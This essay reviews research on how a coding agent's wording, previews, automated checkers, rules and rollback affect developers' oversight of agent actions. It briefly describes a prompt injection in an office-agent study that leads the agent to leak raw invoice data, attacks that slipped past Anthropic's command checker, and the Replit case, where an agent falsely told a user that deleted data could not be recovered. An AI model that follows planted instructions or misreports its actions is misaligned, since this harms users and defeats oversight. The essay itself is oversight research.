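Reviewers can also guard against an agent's tone more easily than against its omissions. Someone who finds an agent too cheerful can ignore its tone and run the tests. But if the standard test run skips the payment tests, a suspicious reviewer will see the same 42 passes as a trusting one, and suspicion will help only if it leads them to ask which tests are missing.

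The main opposing evidence is the experiment in which managers caught fewer errors in a document when they believed an "AI employee" had produced it, though that label changed the AI's role rather than its tone.

Tone probably also matters more when the report is incomplete. A reviewer who reads that nobody ran the payment tests knows what to check, whatever the report's tone. If the agent leaves that out, the reviewer decides whether to look further based on a general impression of the work, and "All done" suggests that nothing is left to check. Cutting "thanks for your patience" would not correct that impression, and neither would replacing the whole message with "42 tests pass."

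## Removing human-like wording and what it costs

A few lines of instructions can remove most human-like wording from a coding agent's messages, but they may also remove warnings, advice and questions that the developer needs. Designers disagreed about whether software should talk like a person long before coding agents existed, and their reasons help show which wording an agent can do without.

### Tools or partners

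Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks to software agents. Ben Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, in which the user selects things on the screen, acts in small steps that are easy to undo, and sees each result within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who can predict what a program will do are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it. He thought human-like software undermined this by deceiving users and making programs harder to predict. He also objected to talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" because it made the computer look responsible for failures that programmers or operators had caused.

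Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that people had too many tasks and too little training to control everything themselves. She said she would not want to repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She thought people could give up control of the details as long as they understood what the agent did and could take over when they wished. But she did not argue for human-like agents, and said that most agents had no human character and that the most successful ones were nearly invisible.

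Delegation therefore does not require a human voice. A coding agent can work alone for an hour and then report its results as drily as any other programming tool. Maes also limited her case to tasks where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm. That clearly excludes work by a coding agent with access to a live database.

Shneiderman (2020) later argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good design can offer high levels of both human control and automation. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, he sees risks in too much of either. He still opposed human-like wording. In a New York Times article quoted by FlowingData, he called the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea". In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 exchange, he discussed a ChatGPT refusal that began "My apologies, but I won't be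 able to help you". He wanted the message to explain that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests, because this would "clarify responsibility". He also called the chatbot's use of "I" deceptive.

Anthropic has made the best-developed case for a human-like character. Its *Claude's Character* (2024) presents character training as part of alignment, which means making a model behave as intended, rather than as a way to make the product more fun. Traits such as honesty and open-mindedness affect what a model does in situations nobody planned for. Anthropic also wanted people to know that the model is not an "objective and infallible source of truth", and it warned that too strong a desire to be engaging would be a bad trait. Anthropic now sets out Claude's character in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training.

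Amanda Askell, who leads this work, gave TIME a reason directly opposed to Shneiderman's. She worried that people might treat a system that "feels robotic" as an authority. She thought they would be less likely to take Claude's answers at face value if it signalled that it could be wrong.

Anthropic's first reason concerns conduct and doesn't require human-like wording, since an honest, careful agent can still print "Payment tests not run". The second, Askell's, does concern wording. The medical experiment partly supports it, although "I'm not sure" reduced agreement with the AI without making it seem more human. Human-sounding wording can also fail to suggest that anything could be wrong, as with a cheerful "All done!"

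However, an agent's character and wording may be hard to separate in practice. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* says personality instructions help control an agent's "decision-making style" as well as its tone. An instruction to write like a machine could therefore change how an agent works, for better or worse.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to prefer a human-like voice. Lionel Robert, who studies how people interact with AI, told the New York Times that users' dependence on chatbots is "problematic" but "good for business" (Hindi, 2025, *Robert*). *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers adjust human-likeness to suit the task and what the system can do, and suggests that code completion needs fewer human-like behaviours than an AI companion. By that reasoning, a coding agent should be fairly plain, though one that plans work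 and asks questions needs more conversation than a tool that finishes a line of code.

### Seven rules for a coding tool

Miller tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 programming tasks, running each one 13 times with seven rules meant to make the model write like a tool and 13 times without them. Each of the 780 conversations consisted of a task and one short follow-up from the user, such as "Good." Miller counted 1,233 human-like markers in the answers written without the rules.

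| Rule | Default wording | Wording under the rule | Markers without the rules | Markers with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first person | "I'll look into that error for you." | "Checking the logs." | 735 | 1 |
| No feelings | "Great question! Unfortunately, the test fails." | "The test suite fails on three cases." | 119 | 0 |
| No hedging | "... might be a race condition." | "Race condition in the connection pool. Unverified." | 116 | 23 |
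| No stated preferences | "It would be better to use a hash map." | "Hash map: O(1) lookup. Array: O(n)." | 3 | 1 |
| No references to earlier remarks | "As I mentioned earlier, the config needs updating." | "The config requires tls_cert_path." | 4 | 6 |
| No conversational framing | "So the issue is that the parser can't handle nesting." | "Parser fails at depth > 3." | 178 | 2 |
| No pleasantries | "Hello! Happy to help! Let's dive in!" | "Reading the diff." | 78 | 0 |

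The rules cut the total number of markers from 1,233 to 33 and the average text per conversation by 49%, from 528 words to 267. The program that counted markers found none in 93% of the conversations with the rules. Many of the remaining hedges described code, as in "could be shorter", and did not suggest an unsure speaker.

Miller's test shows that a model can follow the rules. Miller did not measure the quality of the answers or the behaviour of users, so the test does not show whether the answers stay correct and complete or whether developers check them more carefully. It also does not show whether the missing half of the text was only chatter or included caveats and worked examples. Miller acknowledges these gaps and calls the effect on users the most pressing open question.

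The marker count also favors the rules, because the program searched for many of the phrases the rules prohibited. A model that replaced "not sure" with "unverified" would score no better than one that left out the doubt.

Miller wrote the examples in the table as illustrations, and some of the plain versions contain extra facts, so comparing these pairs would not isolate the effect of tone. For example, "The test suite fails on three cases" includes a number that is missing from "Unfortunately, the test fails", and the phrase "in the connection pool" adds the location of a problem.

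### What users prefer

If people strongly preferred human-like answers, a plain register would be hard to sell. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked for such a preference in more than 400,000 examples from datasets of chatbot answers and users' choices between them. They scored each text by asking an older language model, GPT-2, whether the text was more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

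human-like tone = log [ P("he/she said" + text) / P("it said" + text) ]

A score above zero means the text sounds more like a person. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero, while a string of computer code scores below zero.

Across the datasets, the answers people preferred were slightly less human-like than the ones they rejected. In the dataset with the largest gap, preferred answers scored 0.04 on average and rejected ones 0.08, a difference of about 4% in how likely the text was to come from a person. Greetings seemed to be an exception, but that difference was not statistically significant. In one large collection of real chatbot conversations, the pattern held within every topic.

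These results do not show that tone caused the preference. In one example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous, so that it can do other work while it waits. The rejected answer is "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the preferred one lists ways to do it. Most people would choose the second for its content.

Cheng and colleagues also used a method they call DumT to make a small open model sound less human, training it on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like answer. On 500 prompts where the training clearly changed the tone, a majority of three judges chose the new model's answer 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who preferred the new model's answers called them "less wordy" and "more to the point", and one disliked an AI implying it was sorry. Those who preferred the original found it "friendly"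 and "engaging".

The new model also did better than the original on a benchmark of answer quality, but no better than a model trained on similar pairs without regard to tone. Plain wording sometimes raises the benchmark score by accident. In one set of maths problems, the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and in almost none of the correct ones. So the score is only weak evidence that a plainer model answers as well as the original.

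The more human-like a text was, the lower its score for social status, with a correlation of −0.80. This gives Askell's worry some support, since plain text may sound more authoritative. But GPT-2 also produced the status scores, by comparing phrases such as "he commanded" and "he pleaded", so they do not show that users defer to plain text.

### The settings in current products

Developers can already change how their coding agents write, but the settings change more than tone. *The Official Codex Prompting Guide*, a blog post by Vaughan (2026) about OpenAI's guidance, describes two of Codex's modes. In Friendly mode, the agent explains its reasoning, offers reassurance and checks in often. In Pragmatic mode, it is terse and leaves out remarks such as "Good catch!" A developer who switches to Pragmatic to avoid the praise may also get fewer explanations and fewer chances to correct the agent.

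Anthropic's *Output styles* describes four built-in alternatives to Claude Code's default style, including Explanatory, Learning and Proactive. In Explanatory, Claude adds short notes on why it made its choices. In Learning, it does the same and leaves some of the code for the user to write. In Proactive, Claude makes routine assumptions instead of asking, but it is still instructed to check before deleting data, and permission prompts appear as before.

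The fourth style, Concise, comes closest to Miller's aim of a shorter report. Claude puts the result in the first sentence and omits the introduction, running commentary and closing recap. It still gives error reports, failing test output, security warnings and confirmations for destructive actions in full. Miller's rules list no such exceptions. Anthropic's description of Concise, however, does not mention removing "I" or apologies.

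Users can also write their own style, which could include Miller's rules. But with Claude Code's full system prompt, a custom style removes the built-in software engineering instructions, including those on verifying work, unless its author sets `keep-coding-instructions` to true. If the author misspells that setting, Claude Code ignores it without an error message. A developer who wanted only a plainer tone could end up with an agent that has fewer instructions to check its work. Miller avoided this problem by putting the rules in a project configuration file instead.

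### Testing the costs

The most direct evidence is for the loss of caveats. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite AI answers to sound less human, then sorted the edits into 28 types. Participants almost always removed "I", and many removed expressions of doubt because doubt suggested a mind that could judge itself. One edit turned a tentative list of dog breeds ("Maybe corgi?") into a flat statement about popular pets. Another removed a disclaimer that the system was not designed to diagnose. Some participants thought even "Confidence: 100%" sounded human.

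Participants sometimes added doubt instead of removing it, mostly to statements of opinion. They disagreed about what sounds human, so telling an agent to "sound less human" gives it little guidance on what to keep. Miller's rules give more guidance because they require the model to describe the state of the evidence with words such as "unverified", though nobody has checked how often the model did so.

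"Unverified" also covers both a diagnosis that is almost certainly right and one that is little better than a guess. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, argue that models should express doubt somewhat as people do, with graded words that suit the situation. They acknowledge that such words are vague, since people in earlier studies took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. But percentages can suggest more precision than the system has. Ulmer and colleagues also found that commercial models often express the wrong amount of confidence, with average errors of up to 44% by one common measure.

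A coding agent can often avoid both by reporting what it checked, as in "No test covers refunds". But some doubts aren't based on a test, such as a suspicion that a library behaves differently on the live site. For these, the agent needs a word like "probably" or "might".

Removing human-like wording can also remove recommendations. In Miller's example, O(1) means finding an item takes about the same time however much data there is, and O(n) means it takes longer as the data grows. An experienced programmer will see that this favours the hash map, a structure built for fast lookup, but a beginner may not. Neither learns which option the agent would choose for this project. The people who rewrote AI answers also removed advice, including direct instructions such as "you should".

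Whether this leads developers to make worse choices is still debated. Miller's program found only three stated preferences in 390 default conversations, so the rule may remove little. The model may have given advice in forms the program did not count, such as "Use a hash map", which tells the developer what to do without any human-like cue. A recommendation with reasons gives the user more information to decide with than a bare list of trade-offs. Someone who shares Shneiderman's concern for responsibility might prefer the list because it leaves the choice to the user, but a recommendation with reasons does too.

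Plain wording could also make it harder for a beginner and an agent to work out what the beginner wants. Karami and colleagues list easier access for people who struggle with technology as a claimed benefit of human-like AI. Many participants in the rewriting study also found human-like answers easier to deal with. Neither source tested whether beginners gave better instructions to a human-like coding agent, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

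There is better evidence that reducing human-like tone can remove questions. The model trained with DumT left out follow-up questions along with the pleasantries. One of the published example pairs suggests why. A user asks how to animate part of a web page when it comes into view. The rejected answer is a question about what the user means, while the preferred, less human-like answer gives a method immediately. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to avoid asking questions. That would be a serious loss in a coding agent, because a wrong guess about the task can waste an hour of work. An agent can ask a question without a human-like tone, such as "Should 'buy now' orders also get the discount?"

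Lower enjoyment seems to be a smaller drawback, at least on average. The judges who compared the two models had no clear overall preference, and in Hüholt's experiment most people wanted the plainer version of an agent that controlled heating and lighting. In the rewriting study, some participants called human-like answers entertaining and others called them "creepy". Letting each developer choose would suit both groups. None of these studies followed people for months, so they cannot show whether a dull agent makes its users stop reading its reports.

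Plain wording can also hide who did something. "The file was deleted" contains no human-like cue, but it could mean that the agent, a script, a second agent or the developer deleted it. The developer needs to know which before deciding whether to fix the script or take away a permission. Miller's rules ban "I" without requiring the agent to name the actor another way.

Shneiderman's own alternative to "I won't be able to help" avoids this problem because it names OpenAI. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that, in public debate, saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look less clear than saying a company configured and deployed it. Human-like wording and sentences without an actor can therefore both obscure who is responsible, though none of these sources tested whether developers blame the wrong party after reading such a sentence.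 "I" can also be unclear. If a second agent deleted the file and the main agent reports "I deleted it", the developer may change the wrong agent's permissions.

### One report, rewritten

The invented report below comes at the end of the voucher fix. The middle version leaves out the caveats as well as the friendliness. The version on the right leaves out the social cues but keeps the original's facts.

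| Part | Conversational | Trimmed too far | Plain, with the facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | "All done! We were applying the voucher twice, so I deleted the second call, line 88 of `checkout.py`, and added a test." | "Duplicate voucher call removed. Test added." | "Cause: voucher applied twice. Agent deleted the second call, line 88 of `checkout.py`, and added a test." |
| Tests | "I ran the standard tests and all 42 pass, which is great! The log is in `test.log`. I couldn't run the payment tests without network access, unfortunately." | "42 tests pass." | "Agent ran the standard tests: all 42 pass (`test.log`). Payment tests not run: no network access." |
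| Doubt | "I'm a little worried about 'buy now' orders. I think they skip `cart.py`, so they might be losing their discount, but I haven't tested one." | Nothing | "'Buy now' orders seem to skip `cart.py` and might be losing their discount. Not tested." |
| Advice | "I'd love you to try one before you merge!" | Nothing | "Before merging, test a 'buy now' order." |
| Side effect | "And I'm so sorry, but I ran `cleanup.sh` and it deleted `june.csv`. I haven't restored it yet." | "`june.csv` deleted." | "Agent ran `cleanup.sh`, which deleted `june.csv`. File not restored." |

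The version on the right is about a third shorter than the original. The middle version is much shorter still, mainly because it omits things the developer needs to know. Miller's program would count "might be" as a human-like marker but flag nothing in the middle version, so a low count is a poor target for anyone writing an agent's instructions.

The phrase "Agent deleted" still describes the software as acting. That is accurate, because the agent ran the commands, and the developer can see from it whose permissions to review.

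The rewrite loses a useful signal by removing "I'm so sorry", which marked the deleted file as serious. Without it, the deletion looks no more important than the added test. A plain report has to show importance in some other way, and the simplest is to put the deletion first, so that a developer who reads only one line learns about the missing file.

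## How plain wording compares with other aids to oversight

Rewording an agent's messages changes the impression the agent makes on the user. Other measures give the user more evidence, require more effort to make a decision, or move the checking to another time or another system. Rollback, which restores an earlier state, limits the damage from a wrong decision. The table shows how each might apply to the `make reset-db` command in the voucher example.

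| Measure | What it changes | Possible use for `make reset-db` |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | The user's impression | "Next command: `make reset-db`. Approve?" |
| Preview | The evidence shown | "Deletes 18,400 orders from the live database. Approve?" |
| Forced thinking | The effort required | The developer must name the database before the "yes" button works |
| Automated checker or standing rule | Who checks, and when | A second model, or a rule against resets, blocks the command |
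| Rollback | The cost of a mistake | The tool saves a copy of the database first |

### Giving the check to a second model

Anthropic ran its automated checker on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its paid testers saw. The testers refused 143 and the checker blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed.

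| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose plain wording raised the number of commands the testers detected by half, from 143 to about 215. This assumption is generous, since experiments on the use of "I" and greetings found effects close to zero.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands that pass now | Commands that would pass with plain wording |
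|---|---|---|
| Tester only | 910 | About 838 |
| Tester and checker, both on every command | 110 | 107 |
| Checker only | 116 | 116 |

Better wording would stop about 72 more dangerous commands without the checker, but about 3 more with it, because testers would catch 9 of the commands the checker missed instead of 6. The gain would be closer to 9 if the extra refusals were spread evenly across all the commands that testers had approved. In Claude Code's auto mode, users aren't prompted about commands the checker allows, so better wording could not help with those.

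Testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the checker missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes human review a weaker backup than one would expect from its overall detection rate.

The sum counts only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would score a perfect 1,053. False alarms therefore matter too. At one company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, and some of those blocks may be mistaken. The sum also weights all dangerous commands equally and leaves out actions that are safe but unwanted. The checker targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Deleting line 88 of `checkout.py` is none of these, but it removes the discount for "buy now" customers.

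Among user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, a model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what. In a separate test, the company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the checker, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

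Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Human attention therefore remains necessary for some of the most costly decisions.

### Writing rules in advance

Users can also make decisions before the agent starts by writing rules for it. Yan's experiment tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated everyday agent. Some of the seven actions that went beyond the user's request were safe but possibly unwanted, such as phoning the airport or adding $12 of travel insurance.

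In one group, users approved each action themselves. In another, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the user. In the third, users wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
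| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action. The 14.5-point gap between rule writing and automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

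Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. When prompted, the rules group approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted about every action. Part of the difference arises because people with a "never" rule did not see a prompt. But even counting the actions that triggered no prompt, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in the rules group. People may feel that writing rules has dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random.

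The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, without needing the user's attention. A developer who never wants an agent to reset a live database would do better to forbid it than to require a prompt each time.

The automated review in this experiment also differed from Claude Code's checker. It blocked nothing itself and sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the 53.9% reflects human decisions. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words for all three groups and did not recommend approval. Neutral wording evidently did not stop people from approving many unrequested actions, though some may have welcomed the extra help.

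### Showing what an action will do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on previews, from an experiment with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from a simulated office agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user lets the agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the user knows what the file contains.

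Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of evidence. The table's last two columns, sensitivity (d') and reluctance to refuse (c), are approximations calculated from the published totals.

| What people saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
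| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People judged requests better when they had more evidence, and they were also more willing to refuse them. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging the facts around the consequence reduced bad approvals by another 8 points, but that difference could be due to chance.

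At these speeds, reviewing fifty prompts would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 with the consequence view. Real sessions contain far fewer bad requests than this experiment did, so people might stop reading previews, just as they stop reading other prompts.

A preview can also be wrong. The facts in the previews came from a monitoring program that records what the agent does and doesn't rely on the agent's own account. In a separate test, the program detected 107 of 120 violations. For violations that depended on several earlier events, its detection rate fell from 86% to 64% when part of the record was missing. A user who sees a preview with no sign of trouble may check less than one who sees no preview. Hossain and colleagues did not test this, but they call for a study in which people see deliberately wrong summaries.

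There is still no direct evidence that previews help with coding agents. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future research. The office-agent experiment supports the hypothesis, but its participants were not developers looking at shell commands.

Another way to add evidence is to show several answers to the same question. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether this would make a model seem less human and prevent undue trust. They showed 19 people at a university one answer from GPT-4 or ten at once. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, human-likeness or workload, but a study this small could have missed a moderate effect.

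In interviews, participants said they had compared the ten answers to check them. One who saw conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. Two thought variation made the model more human-like. Differences between several patches could show a developer a decision worth checking, but if all ten patches removed the "buy now" discount, comparing them would not reveal the change.

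### Making mistakes reversible

Users can be less careful when they can reliably undo an agent's actions. The earlier calculation compared a case where missing a bad action did 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one with a case where both errors were equally harmful. Users needed 19 times stronger evidence to refuse an action in the second case. A saved copy that made the two errors equally harmful would therefore make quick approval much more reasonable.

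When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, 34 of 175 answers (19%) mentioned limiting or undoing damage. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and Git, a system that stores earlier versions of code. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins to permanent actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes matching human checks to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable.

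These sources offer preferences and proposals. None measured whether rollback reduces lasting harm from coding agents, or whether people check less once they have it. If they do check less, some of the benefit will disappear, particularly for actions that rollback doesn't cover, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

Someone also has to notice the mistake and know that it can be fixed. Customers could lose their "buy now" discounts for weeks before anyone restores line 88. In the Replit case, the deleted data was recoverable, but the agent told the user that it wasn't.

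### Making people think before they approve

Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Depending on the forcing design, people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

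When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs, while correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so people using the forcing designs still relied on the AI a good deal too much.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of design (56% and 57%). The improvement on wrong suggestions should have raised it by about five points, so people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. Forcing may have made them more sceptical of all suggestions, as well as better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

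Buçinca and colleagues also found that people did worst on wrong suggestions with the systems they liked and trusted most. The average difference in willingness to use the system often was small, though, at 3.78 out of 5 for the ordinary designs and 3.62 for the forcing ones, and could be chance. People did reliably find the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved reliably with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

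A coding tool could hide the agent's explanation until the developer has said which database the command will reset. Nobody in this experiment used a coding agent, though. A 30-second wait on each of fifty prompts would also add 25 minutes to a session, so this design makes sense only for a few risky decisions.

Spacing out the checks is less demanding. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, who are not the team behind the trivia game, developed a method for placing confirmations inside a long task. For each stretch of work, it weighs the time a check takes against the time an undetected error would cost:

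expected time = time to check + chance of an error × time to find, correct and redo the work

If each step is 90% reliable, an agent has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error, so checking partway can save a lot of repeated work. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 90%, and frequent checks are harder to justify.

In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Confirmations during the task reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. They shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early but lengthened it by about 4.5% when the error came late.

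The experiment measured time and preference, not whether people stopped more harmful actions. The method also assumes that a user who checks will notice any error. That is a poor assumption for permission prompts, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. But a developer who stops to look at partial results may pay more attention than one who answers a stream of prompts.

### Approving a whole plan

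Claude Code users often reject plans, but even a plan that people read closely may mislead them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making card payments. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps and then carried it out. Depending on their group, people could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

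Taking part helped people repair poor plans and fix errors during execution. It did not make their trust match how well the agent had done, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. Taking part also required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. In some tasks, users made the plan worse. The agent was an older model and the work was not coding, but a convincing plan for the voucher fix could mislead a developer in the same way.

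*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a command. For example, "Reset the test database, then run the tests" is a sensible plan, but the command will reset the live database if the configuration file points to it. Plan approval is therefore better for catching a wrong approach, and individual commands still need a checker or preview.

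### Where wording could still help

Users still read plans, questions and reports in the agent's own words, and only they know whether they wanted a safe action. A message such as "Plan also changes `cart.py`, which the request did not mention" could help them notice an unwanted change. A friendly agent could give the same information, so the benefit would come from the content rather than the plain wording.

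The main advantage of a plain tone is that it takes the user no extra time. In the office-agent experiment, the fuller evidence roughly doubled the time people took to decide. In Miller's test, plain-wording rules cut the agent's text by half. If developers spend a fixed amount of time reading, removing thanks and praise could leave them more time for a preview or a test result. Nobody has checked whether they would use the time that way.

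A casual tone might also weaken a good preview. If the agent says "Just a quick cleanup before I test!", the preview "Deletes 18,400 orders from the live database" could seem less alarming. Researchers could test this by showing developers the same safe and harmful commands, with and without a preview, in a casual or plain tone, and counting how many they refuse. If developers rely more on the preview than on tone, tone should have its largest effect when there is no preview.

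Without waiting for the result, tool makers can generate permission prompts from recorded facts and leave out the agent's prose, as Hossain and colleagues did for their reviewers and Anthropic does for its checker.
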